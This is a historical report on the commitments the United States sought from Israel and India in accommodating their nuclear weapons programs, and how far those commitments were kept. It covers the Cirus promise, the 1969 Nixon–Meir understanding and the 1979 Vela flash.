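# Conditions attached to accommodating Israel's and India's nuclear programs, and how well they were kept

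## The two programs, and how to judge whether a condition was kept

Israel and India both built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other member to stay without such weapons. The United States opposed both programs but later accommodated them. In this report, accommodation means a great power's decision to accept another state's strategic program instead of trying to end it. In return, the United States wanted Israel not to test a nuclear weapon or publicly declare that it had one, terms that rest largely on an unwritten understanding from 1969. It wanted India, among other things, to separate its civil and military nuclear plants, open the civil ones to international inspection and continue its halt to testing, under a deal that President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh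 announced on 18 July 2005.

Much of the later argument over these terms repeats an older argument about a promise India made to Canada in 1956. Following it requires a little physics and treaty law.

### Plutonium, safeguards and the treaty

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium, and reactors produce the plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which turns into plutonium-239 over some days after absorbing a neutron in a reactor. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which is highly radioactive, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid behind heavy shielding and extracts the plutonium chemically. Without a reprocessing plant, a state with a reactor cannot separate the plutonium from its spent fuel.

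The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki used only six kilograms of plutonium, as the American law professor Gary Milhollin noted in *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987). By a common rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 40-megawatt research reactor that runs 250 days a year makes about ten kilograms. The US Congressional Research Service put the joint output of India's 40-megawatt Cirus and 100-megawatt Dhruva reactors at 25 to 35 kilograms a year, which is consistent with that rule. Reactors of this kind need heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so the reactor can run on unenriched uranium. Few countries made heavy water, which gave the sellers some leverage.

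Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect diversion of nuclear material from permitted uses. Full-scope safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. According to Ahlström's *Legal aspects of the Indian–US Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, they aim to detect diversion in a timely way and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Item-specific safeguards cover only the plants and materials listed in an agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan have only item-specific safeguards, so inspectors may visit some plants in each country but not others.

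Inspections have limits even at the sites they cover. Milhollin distinguished timely detection from timely warning. The IAEA aimed to detect missing plutonium oxide within the one to three weeks a state would need to turn it into a bomb, but evaluating the discrepancy, reporting it and bringing it before the agency's Board of Governors would take an estimated six months. According to the figures Milhollin had in 1987, the measurement error at a reprocessing plant was at least about 1 percent and could reach 10 percent in practice. For the 1,300 kilograms of plutonium then in spent fuel from Tarapur, a US-built power station in India, this meant that between 13 and 130 kilograms could go missing unnoticed. A clean inspection report therefore rules out only diversions from listed sites that are large enough to detect.

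The NPT requires full-scope safeguards for every member without nuclear weapons, and it counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2005) explains that India could therefore join only as a non-nuclear state. Squassoni's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2005) recounts that Indian diplomats were active in negotiating the treaty, but their government then refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's program, had raised a similar objection during the drafting of the IAEA's statute, complaining that its controls would bind only the countries that came to the agency for help. Because of the same cutoff date, Israel could have joined the NPT only by giving up the weapons option and opening all its plants.

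### Dimona and Trombay

Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s with French help. Norway sold Israel heavy water in return for a pledge to use it peacefully. Milhollin later criticized Norway for years of lax controls and urged it to seek American help in holding Israel to the pledge. The reactor has never been under IAEA safeguards, and Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

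India developed its nuclear program openly, mixing military and civil purposes from the start. It set up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1948, agreed with Canada on the Cirus reactor in 1956, and in 1959 bought designs for a reprocessing plant from Vitro International, an American firm whose parent had worked on the US plant at Hanford. Sarkar (2022), in *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the program, calls the sale legitimate and uncontroversial at the time. Because Indian engineers built the plant themselves, at Trombay near Bombay, it came under no safeguards. It processed plutonium from Cirus, which was subject to a peaceful-use condition, but the plant itself had no such condition. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. India exploded its own device on 18 May 1974, and in May 1998 it conducted a series of tests and declared itself a nuclear-weapon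 state.

### The Cirus promise

Canada gave India the CIRUS reactor as development aid, under an agreement of 28 April 1956. The name stands for Canada, India and the United States, which supplied the heavy water. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, records that the reactor was to be used only for peaceful purposes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), the promise also covered the fissile material. A declassified summary at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the more detailed terms of a letter on Canadian fuel for the reactor: plutonium made from that fuel was to be used only for peaceful purposes, India's own commission would keep the records, inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year, and Canada could ask for a joint audit. India promised to use the American heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic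 energy for peaceful purposes".

These phrases leave open whether an explosion can be peaceful, which was still debated in those years. The United States had a program, Plowshare, to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosives. It set off a 29-kiloton device under New Mexico in 1967 and fired its last gas-stimulation shot on 17 May 1973, a year and a day before India's explosion. The NPT has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions.

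The suppliers had warning that India might make a nuclear explosive. In June 1968, Canadian inspectors at Trombay found data that unsettled them, according to declassified papers described in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. Papers at the National Security Archive show that the United States considered plans for a peaceful explosive "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability. In a 1970 aide-memoire, the United States told India that it would not regard explosives made with Cirus plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever their purpose. In 1972, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board judged that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

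The device exploded about a hundred meters under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. India gave the yield as 12 kilotons, and other estimates go as low as eight. Indian scientists spoke of oil extraction and mining, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called India "a nuclear country, not a nuclear weapons country". On the day of the explosion, Schneider (1974) set out the 1956 wording and the 1970 notice in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable to the US ambassador to India. He observed that the Indians did not agree with the American interpretation, reviewed Indian officials' public statements about their plans, and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

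The parties interpreted the promise differently. India held that the explosion was peaceful because its purpose was peaceful, and that it broke no treaty. India had not signed the NPT, and the 1963 test ban, which it had signed, permits underground explosions. The United States held that the purpose was irrelevant, since a device that can shift rock can also destroy a city. Canada took the same view of its own agreement and ended nuclear cooperation. Its regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, still describes the 1974 device as India's first atomic bomb, made with plutonium from a Canadian-made reactor. As late as December 2005, the Canadian government urged that India put Cirus under safeguards to "respect the peaceful uses assurance of our original agreement".

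The US government never reached a formal finding. After the explosion, the State Department said that India had mixed American heavy water with its own, so nobody could establish the origin of the plutonium conclusively. Milhollin disputed this. The department had conceded that the reactor held only American water at start-up. He estimated that a reactor like Cirus loses about 0.3 percent of its heavy water a year, or 3 to 4 percent over the ten to fourteen years before the test (accounts of its start-up date differ). Nearly all the water in the reactor in 1974 was therefore American, unless India had deliberately drained the original supply. When senators asked again in 2005, the State Department called the old debate "inconclusive" because of the doubt about the water and the lack of a shared understanding of "peaceful purposes". If Milhollin's loss rate is right, only the second reason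 has much force.

The explosion had limited immediate consequences for India. Canada's withdrawal did hurt India, which in 1976 accepted an expensive delay to its second Rajasthan power reactor rather than meet Canadian demands about its other plants. But the State Department took no action, and in June 1974 the consortium of India's aid donors pledged $1.4 billion, $200 million more than the year before. The main response was to set rules for future trade. Washington brought the main exporters together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, and in 1978 Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to states not recognized as nuclear-weapon states.

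*Heavy Water Cheaters* (Foreign Policy, 1987) explains that suppliers routinely ask for two guarantees, a pledge of peaceful use and inspection. The Cirus reactor had the pledge but very little inspection. Canada had already secured stronger inspection for its power reactors at Rajasthan, where a 1971 agreement with the IAEA put the agency in charge of safeguards. The pledge there still used the words "only for peaceful purposes". Stricter inspection at Cirus might have shown where the plutonium went, but it could not have settled what "peaceful" meant.

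### The American penalty laws

Congress also tried to set the consequences of certain acts in advance. It passed two amendments, named after Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, in 1976 and 1977, and re-enacted them in 1994 as sections 101 and 102 of the Arms Export Control Act. The Symington amendment, now titled *Nuclear enrichment transfers* in the U.S. Code, covers enrichment. The Glenn amendment, now titled *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, covers reprocessing and nuclear explosions, along with some other transfers.

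| Act | What the United States cuts off | How a president can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying or receiving enrichment equipment, materials or technology on or after 4 August 1977 (Symington) | Economic and military aid, military credits | No penalty if, before delivery, both sides agree to multilateral management where available and the recipient accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear fuel and facilities. Otherwise the president must certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests and that he has reliable assurances that the country will not acquire nuclear weapons |
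| Supplying or receiving reprocessing equipment, materials or technology on or after 4 August 1977 (Glenn) | The same | No exception for plants under safeguards. The president must certify that a cut-off would seriously prejudice US nonproliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security |
| A nuclear explosion by a non-nuclear-weapon state, under the text in force since mid-1994 (Glenn) | Aid other than food and humanitarian relief, arms sales and licenses, government credit, support for international loans, US bank loans to the government, some technology exports | A delay of up to 30 days of congressional session; after that, a waiver only if Congress passes a joint resolution |

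Each penalty in the table applies only to a country that "the President determines" has done the act, and for explosions he may not delegate that power. Once he makes the finding, he must report it and impose the sanctions "forthwith". The law sets no deadline for the finding itself and gives nobody else the power to make it. If no president attributes an explosion to a country, that country faces no penalty under this law, however good the evidence.

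The amendment uses the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so Israel and India remain non-nuclear-weapon states in American law whatever they have built. Its 1977 cutoff excludes the French help at Dimona and the Vitro designs.

In 1998 President Clinton found that India had triggered the explosion clause and imposed the sanctions. On 14 July, two months after the tests, Congress exempted Agriculture Department credits, medicines and bank loans for fertilizer. In October 1999 it authorized the president to waive the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan, and he used that authority in part that month and again in March 2000. The United States lifted the rest in 2001, which Ahlström attributes to India's support against terrorism and, perhaps more, to its importance as a counterbalance to China.

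### Five questions and five verdicts

The Cirus dispute lasted decades partly because people were arguing about different things, some about the wording, others about the heavy water or about what Canada was entitled to do. To keep these issues separate, we ask the same five questions about every condition, in the same order.

1. What exactly did the state promise, and in what form? A treaty clause, a statement to parliament and an oral understanding do not bind alike, and an American statute binds the American president, not India.
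2. Who decides whether the state met the condition? It may be an inspectorate, the other party, a single official, or nobody.
3. What evidence would show a breach? The answer should come before anyone looks at the record. For some promises no obtainable evidence would do.
4. What does the evidence show?
5. What follows a breach, on paper and in practice?

The answers lead to one of five verdicts. A condition was *kept* if the state did what it promised, or refrained from what it renounced, and there is evidence of this beyond the state's own word. It was *kept as worded but not as the asking side meant it* if the conduct fits a fair reading of the text but defeats the purpose that the asking side had made known. It was *broken* if the conduct fits no fair reading. It is *not testable on open evidence* if the deciding facts are secret or nobody was ever in a position to collect them. It was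 *never triggered* if it applies only after an event that has not happened, as with a penalty for testing when no test took place. In that case, the record does not show whether anyone would have applied it.

The second verdict best fits the 1974 explosion. The United States had told India in the 1970 aide-memoire how it interpreted the promise, but one party's notice, fourteen years after signature, does not change an agreement, and the United States was itself setting off explosions that it called peaceful. Many nonproliferation specialists would still say the promise was broken, because India went ahead knowing the American interpretation. Most observers assume that after 1974 Cirus made plutonium for India's weapons program. If it did, India broke the promise even by its own interpretation, since nobody claims that a warhead is a peaceful device. No international inspector followed that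 plutonium, so the charge is not testable on open evidence.

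## What Israel was asked for and what it gave, 1961 to 1970

Canada had a written promise for the Cirus reactor but very little inspection, whereas the United States began with Israel by asking to see the plant. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr 2006) recounts how American officials worked out in December 1960 what the site near Dimona was for, two years after Israel began building there in secret. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, and William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, have between them published many of the American documents on which any account of these years depends.

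American demands shrank over the following decade. President John F. Kennedy wanted inspections. By 1968 officials wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to possess a bomb. In September 1969 President Richard Nixon seems to have asked only that Israel not test a bomb or reveal that it had one.

### The visits to Dimona

Kennedy feared a world of 20 or 30 nuclear states within a decade or two. If the United States could not restrain a small, friendly country like Israel, it could hardly expect to persuade West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons. He insisted on periodic inspections of Dimona (Cohen and Burr, *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*). American officials had wanted the IAEA to monitor the reactor, but American teams went instead (Cohen and Burr, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, 2015). Under President Lyndon Johnson, the visits were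 meant to be annual and to verify Prime Minister Levi Eshkol's pledge that Dimona served only peaceful purposes. The last visit was in July 1969.

The US Atomic Energy Commission conducted the visits, but Israel controlled what the teams saw. In July 1969 the Israelis restricted the visit so tightly that the team could not make a "full examination". The American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit but did not get one. According to papers in the National Security Archive's document collection *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the team also blamed the US government, which it believed would not back a real inspection in which members felt authorized to ask "directly pertinent questions".

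Earlier teams had found little to alarm them. The team of early 1964 concluded that Dimona's mission was peaceful for the time being. According to an article in Haaretz, it also thought the project "ambitious" for a country of Israel's means, because the Israelis openly wanted to be self-sufficient in almost all of the nuclear fuel cycle. Cohen and Burr report that inspectors found no evidence of weapons work in 1964 or 1965 but considered regular visits essential.

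Most of Johnson's officials believed that Israel had no plans to make plutonium for weapons. But after meeting Israeli leaders in January 1965, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that he was almost certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). As late as December 1967, the State Department's official view was that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon". Cohen and Burr believe that Israel had a device by then.

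The teams had missed an underground plant for separating plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona worker, revealed the weapons work there in October 1986, and French sources confirmed his account to the London *Sunday Times*, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. If Dimona supplied the plutonium for the first device, Israel had broken Eshkol's pledge, however the pledge is read, because Israel, unlike India, never claimed to want nuclear explosives for mining.

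The visits were also meant to reassure Egypt. Johnson hoped that President Gamal Abdel Nasser would be less inclined to start an arms race if he heard that Dimona was peaceful. Eshkol thought it far better to keep Nasser guessing, and accepted the idea of assurances only when he visited Washington in June 1964. Israel later made keeping others guessing its settled policy, usually called opacity, under which it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

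### The word "introduce"

In 1965 Israel also promised in writing that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. This non-introduction pledge does not mention research, plutonium or building a weapon. The word "first" leaves Israel free to introduce nuclear weapons if an Arab state does so before it. Otherwise, what the pledge forbids depends on what "introduce" means.

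In conversation, Israeli officials went further than the pledge. In 1969 they were still saying, publicly and privately, that Israel did not have nuclear weapons and would not acquire them unless another state in the region did so first. American officials recorded this in a May 1969 study, which is in the same declassified file as Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, a memorandum to Nixon from Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson.

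The argument over the verb peaked in November 1968, when Israel was negotiating to buy American F-4 Phantom jets. The NPT had just opened for signature, and American officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to sign. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated with Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador and a former general.

Rabin told Warnke that a country introduces nuclear weapons only when it has tested one and made its existence public. He called this his personal view, based on his military experience. In the same talks he argued that the purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter, and that for this "there must be public acknowledgment". His view has a certain logic, since a bomb can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

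Warnke's definition was much stricter. In the letter that closed the negotiations, the United States stated that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms by a Middle East power" would count as introducing them. Israel did not accept this, and Johnson told Warnke to back off. In the final letters each government reserved its own interpretation (Burr and Cohen 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*).

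Israel accepted two conditions for the jets: it reaffirmed the non-introduction pledge and agreed not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. The United States added in its letter that any action inconsistent with these undertakings would be "unusual and compelling circumstances", which were grounds for canceling the sale. Under the American definition of introduction, a single finished bomb would have been enough to cancel it. But Johnson had already rejected a State and Defense Department proposal to make the jets conditional on a halt to Israel's nuclear and missile programs, so Israel had reason to doubt that any president would use the clause.

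Warnke also told Rabin that the United States had learned facts about the program that came as a "surprise and shock". Those facts are still classified. Years later Warnke told Cohen that when he heard Rabin's definition, he realized Israel already had the bomb.

### The 1969 review

Nixon took office in January 1969 with little enthusiasm for the NPT. On 5 February the White House told the agencies that the United States would ratify it, but forbade any plan to press other countries to sign. On 15 February Warnke, who had stayed on temporarily at the Pentagon, urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a serious effort to halt Israel's work on nuclear weapons and missiles, starting with an approach by the president.

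Laird took up the idea. In March, Ralph Earle of the Pentagon's international security office set out a plan in *Stopping the Introduction of Nuclear Weapons Into the Middle East* (1969). The United States would tell Israel to stop certain activities, give private assurances and sign the NPT, and in return would promise steady military aid. Earle also drafted letters for Nixon and Meir to exchange, but they never sent such letters, which is a large part of why the matter is still disputed.

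Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, brought the question under White House control. On 11 April he ordered the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA to produce a study, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for nonproliferation policy, and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose people had been inside Dimona.

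The study, ready on 30 May, did not settle how far Israel had got. It drew on circumstantial evidence that Israel had fissile material and unconfirmed reports that it was building weapons. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the region, had suggested in April that Israel might keep every component of a bomb ready but hold off on final assembly and testing.

The departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise privately not to produce nuclear weapons. They also agreed that they could not make Israel give up the ability to build them, because its program was too advanced and its people could not unlearn what they knew. The State Department therefore proposed a lenient reading of the treaty, under which the United States would tacitly treat Israel as complying as long as it did not complete a nuclear explosive. The NPT prohibits members without nuclear weapons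 from manufacturing them, so Israel's compliance would depend on when manufacture was considered to begin.

American officials disagreed about pressuring Israel. The drafters thought only two things were likely to stop it from building the bomb: a peace settlement with the Arabs, or an American decision to make the bomb a major issue in relations with Israel. No settlement was in sight. The Pentagon wanted to tell Israel at once that its supply of weapons, starting with the Phantoms, depended on its answer.

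The Pentagon's case, set out in the study in Richardson's file, rested on Israel's military position. Israel depended heavily on American arms because its other suppliers had proved unreliable. It was also so far ahead of its neighbors, and would remain so for at least a year, that the United States could hold back aircraft without putting it in much danger. Defense officials argued that many Israeli officers would not want to give up assured deliveries of conventional weapons to get nuclear missiles. They put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 percent, without explaining the figure. They also argued that waiting would not avoid a confrontation. If Israel continued its nuclear program, it would meet the American definition of introducing nuclear weapons, and the United States would then have to cancel the sale under its own letter.

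The State Department replied that threatening to cut off conventional weapons was self-defeating, because the fewer Israel had, the more it would want nuclear ones. It also argued that a cutoff would be hard to defend to the American public while Arab commandos were attacking Israel, and that the Israelis would know this and doubt a cutoff could last. Some department officials also wanted to save their leverage for peace talks. They preferred to begin with persuasion and leave the threat implicit. The department's politico-military bureau disagreed and wanted to remind Israel of Warnke's letter from the outset.

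Sisco had already pointed out in April that stopping Israel would require a threat to the whole relationship, with a political fight at home, and that half-measures such as using arms deliveries as leverage would be "futile and probably counterproductive". The Pentagon had a good answer to the worry about Israel's safety, at least for a year. Its answer to Sisco was weaker, because the threat would work only if Israel believed the president would carry it out.

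### Nixon and the Phantoms

Senior officials softened the demands further when they met on 26 June. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense and one of the strongest advocates of pressure, said that if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program", and nobody objected.

By July the group had agreed to ask Israel to sign the NPT by the end of the year, to confirm in writing that "introduction" meant possession, and to stop making the Jericho, a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. The planners called early signature and ratification of the treaty their "minimum objective". In a footnote they added that the administration could privately tolerate any activity short of assembling a complete device.

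Under the plan, Richardson and Packard would first mention Israel's request for early delivery of the Phantoms, then raise these points with Rabin, without explicitly making delivery depend on his answers. If he stonewalled at a second meeting, they would tell him that Israel's silence put future arms supplies in question. The approaching delivery of the first Phantoms, due in September, would add to the pressure. On 14 July Packard wrote to Laird that failing to press Israel would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel" and leave Israel in control of matters dangerous to American security.

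Kissinger weighed the same choice in *Israeli Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon with enclosures dated 19 July. It is unclear whether he sent it. He still thought the United States could use the undelivered jets to get Israel to sign the NPT and to define "introduction" as physical possession. He hoped to persuade the Israelis that the treaty had enough loopholes to let their weapons research continue. He also conceded that the program might be impossible to stop, and he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He suggested that the real American aim might be to keep an Israeli bomb "from becoming an established international fact".

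He reasoned that an acknowledged Israeli bomb would do harm that a secret one might not. The May study had predicted that an acknowledged bomb would drive Arab states away from the NPT and force the Soviet Union to respond on their behalf. If secrecy was enough to prevent most of this, the United States needed only for Israel to stay silent about its arsenal, and no longer needed to know what was in it.

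Nixon had probably decided about the jets before Kissinger finished the memorandum. On 16 July Kissinger told Richardson by telephone that the president was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage. Nixon approved the approach to Rabin, but without the threat to withhold the jets. Because he never allowed that threat, there is no way to tell whether the Pentagon's 75 percent estimate was right.

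Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July. Richardson called an Israeli bomb a potential "tragedy for the Middle East" and put the three requests to him. Rabin gave no assurances. He argued against asking for more by pointing out that the Dimona visits already gave the United States a close look at Israel's nuclear work, although those visits had failed to find the weapons program. The Americans turned down his request for earlier delivery of the jets and set no deadline for a reply to their own requests. A month later Rabin said that the subject was difficult so close to an Israeli election, and that Meir would deal with it when she met Nixon.

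### What Israel answered

Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. Shortly beforehand, the State Department had warned Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb" and advised him to press Meir for a promise not to possess one. No written record of the conversation is available. Nixon later told Barbour that he had dictated one, but when an aide asked for it for the officials who had to carry out the policy, Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on the request.

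Rabin gave Kissinger informal answers to the three requests soon after the meeting, and on 15 October he delivered the formal ones to Richardson.

| American request, July 1969 | Israeli answer | What Nixon did |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the NPT | In October, that the next government would study it. On 23 February 1970, that Israel had "no intention" of signing | In October, approved a message asking Meir to make a vigorous effort to win over her cabinet. No pressure followed the refusal |
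| Confirm that "introduction" means possession | Introduction means the "transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country" | Approved Kissinger's advice to accept Israel's informal wording, that it would not become a nuclear power |
| Do not produce or deploy Jericho missiles | No operational deployment for at least three years | Accepted, provided that Israel discussed the matter again in 1971 or before deploying |

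Richardson told Nixon that Israel's answer on the introduction of nuclear weapons was "not directly responsive". Kissinger had asked Rabin how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin had replied only that the Israelis preferred their own wording.

Rabin pointed out that this wording followed the NPT. Kissinger used this to argue that Israel had in effect privately accepted the treaty's main obligation, under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or acquire them. But because of the treaty's 1967 cutoff date, Israel could never count as a nuclear-weapon state, whatever it built or tested later. The wording can therefore be read either as a promise not to have a bomb or as no restriction at all. Kissinger seems to have valued it mainly as something to have on record. He told Nixon it would give the administration a "rationale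 for standing down".

### What Nixon and Meir agreed

The best evidence about the meeting is the memoranda Kissinger wrote to Nixon in the following weeks. In them, he reported that the president had told Meir his primary concern was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". Kissinger was not in the room, but Nixon could have corrected his account, so the memoranda are good evidence of what Nixon asked for. They are much weaker evidence of what Meir promised, and Kissinger wrote that she "may have made some commitment" privately.

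Later events are consistent with an agreement between Nixon and Meir. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of their conversation, Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House also ended the Dimona visits, but lower-level officials did not know this, and one at the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to arrange a visit in June 1970. None of the papers shows that Meir asked for an end to the visits or that Nixon offered it. He may have seen no further use for them, since a team that found a bomb would have forced him to act.

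Cohen and Burr also reconstruct the conversation, in what they call "informed speculation". They think Nixon probably asked Meir to be frank, and that she probably acknowledged, openly or tacitly, that Israel could already make nuclear weapons. They think she may also have described the weapons as a last resort. Some evidence supports this account. Meir had held since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the United States the truth about its program. Many years later, Nixon said on television that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb, but he would not name his source.

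Cohen and Burr drop that caution in a later article, *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* (2014). They write that the two leaders "made a secret deal" under which the United States accepted Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel did not acknowledge it publicly, and add that neither government has ever confirmed the deal. Their account is the most plausible because it explains why the pressure and the visits stopped within months of each other, but a looser arrangement would also explain this. Nixon may have told Meir what he would accept, and Meir may have had nothing to concede, since her government had never planned to announce a bomb.

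### The promise and what the United States gave for it

Israel's written promise consists of the non-introduction pledge and Rabin's sentence about becoming a nuclear weapon country. The unwritten promise has to be inferred, and its most defensible wording is that Israel would not carry out nuclear tests or publicly declare or display a nuclear weapon. No paper released so far shows Israel promising Nixon that it would not build or keep one.

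American officials recorded Rabin as defining a nuclear weapon in 1968 as one that had been tested and was publicly known, so a secret test would not have met his definition. Burr and Cohen paraphrase him as saying that either a test or a public acknowledgment would be enough. Kissinger's version of Nixon's request covers testing separately from visibility, so it is the better guide to what the United States wanted. The difference matters for any secret test, including the one some people suspect caused a flash that an American Vela satellite recorded in 1979.

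In return, the United States stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT, stopped sending teams to Dimona, and kept quiet about what it knew. In 1975 the State Department refused to endorse the CIA's conclusion that Israel had nuclear weapons, even in a classified congressional hearing. The evidence for the American side of the arrangement is almost entirely conduct of this kind. When Rabin asked in February 1970 for an assurance that arms sales would not depend on the NPT, Kissinger was noncommittal.

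The 1969 understanding had no known penalty for breaking it. The cancellation clause in the American letter of 1968 applied only to the Phantoms, so it could no longer be used once Israel had them.

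## Whether Israel kept its promises not to test and not to declare

Outsiders can partly check whether Israel has kept both promises, although nobody inspects it for compliance. A nuclear explosion gives off light, sound and radioactive material that can travel thousands of kilometers, and a declaration has to be public. Nixon's request about testing, as Kissinger reported it, covered secret tests as well as open ones. The case that Israel has tested a weapon rests almost entirely on a flash of light that an American satellite recorded far south of Africa in September 1979. Several remarks by Israelis bear on whether the country kept its promise not to declare.

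### The flash of 22 September 1979

Israel was a party to the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear explosions above ground. The United States launched its Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to watch for such explosions. Shortly before 01:00 Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, one of them, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, all from known nuclear tests (Krzyzaniak 2019, *Double Flash*).

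A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because the fireball briefly blocks the light from its own interior, as Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a technical reanalysis from 2017. Within a microsecond the bomb becomes a gas at about ten million degrees, and its X-rays heat the surrounding air. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as the shock wave at its edge cools while still blocking the light from inside. As the shock wave expands further, it becomes transparent and the hotter interior shines through. This second flash lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of the energy. Natural processes might match either the brightness or the timing of this pattern, but not both.

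The timing also indicates the size of the explosion, because larger fireballs develop more slowly. The light from the 1979 event reached its minimum after 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53, which suggests a yield of one or two kilotons, less than a tenth of the Nagasaki bomb's.

The first experts to examine the data thought it was probably a bomb. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) published the conclusions of three scientists who reviewed the data for the CIA. They included Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. The three found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere". In a letter of 18 October, Garwin wrote that he would bet two to one on an explosion.

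There were reasons for doubt from the start. Two other working Vela satellites recorded nothing, as did two early-warning satellites whose coverage partly overlapped with Vela 6911's. Heavy cloud might explain this, or any explosion might have been out of their view. American aircraft searched the southern hemisphere for fallout and found none. Vela 6911 was ten years old and more than two years past its design life.

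### The White House panel

In late October President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists to examine the signal, under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Press asked them whether it could have had a natural cause or been a false alarm. In May 1980 the Ruina panel concluded that it "was probably not from a nuclear explosion". Garwin, who was a member, had changed his mind. Another member told a journalist that the panel had first put the odds at four to one in favor of an explosion and had ended at four to one against, or about one chance in five that it was a bomb.

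The panel's main objection concerned the satellite's two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other. When both view the same distant flash, a given reading on one should always go with the same reading on the other. In the first pulse the readings matched those from twelve earlier nuclear tests, but in the second they did not. The panel took this as a sign that the light came from something close to the satellite, where sensors 30 centimeters apart would have different views. It suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. Over the years the Vela satellites had collected about a hundred unexplained signals, nicknamed the "zoo", and the panel thought this was probably another.

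Wright and De Geer offer a different explanation for the mismatch. The sensors normally subtracted background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered them. Changes in the background as the satellite turned were then added to the recording. In recordings of earlier explosions, this effect usually began to show after about 100 milliseconds. In tests of Vela 6911 after the 1979 event, it sometimes appeared within 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once after only two. The effect was usually larger in the more sensitive sensor, so it could have distorted the second pulse in the way the panel found suspicious.

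The panel had little recent evidence against this explanation. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault erased the second half of every recording Vela 6911 made of a nuclear test. The satellite detected one confirmed explosion between the end of the fault and the 1979 event, but it was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The panel was therefore comparing the old satellite's performance in 1979 with its performance at least seven years earlier. The panel's report did not mention the fault.

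The shape of the satellite counts against the debris theory. Vela 6911 had 26 sides, 24 of them covered with solar panels, and only the six panels next to the sensors could have thrown debris promptly into their view. Most of the material knocked off a brittle solar panel flies straight out from its surface, which here means away from the sensors. A 1980 study for the government called the possibility that a single piece of debris produced both pulses "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason".

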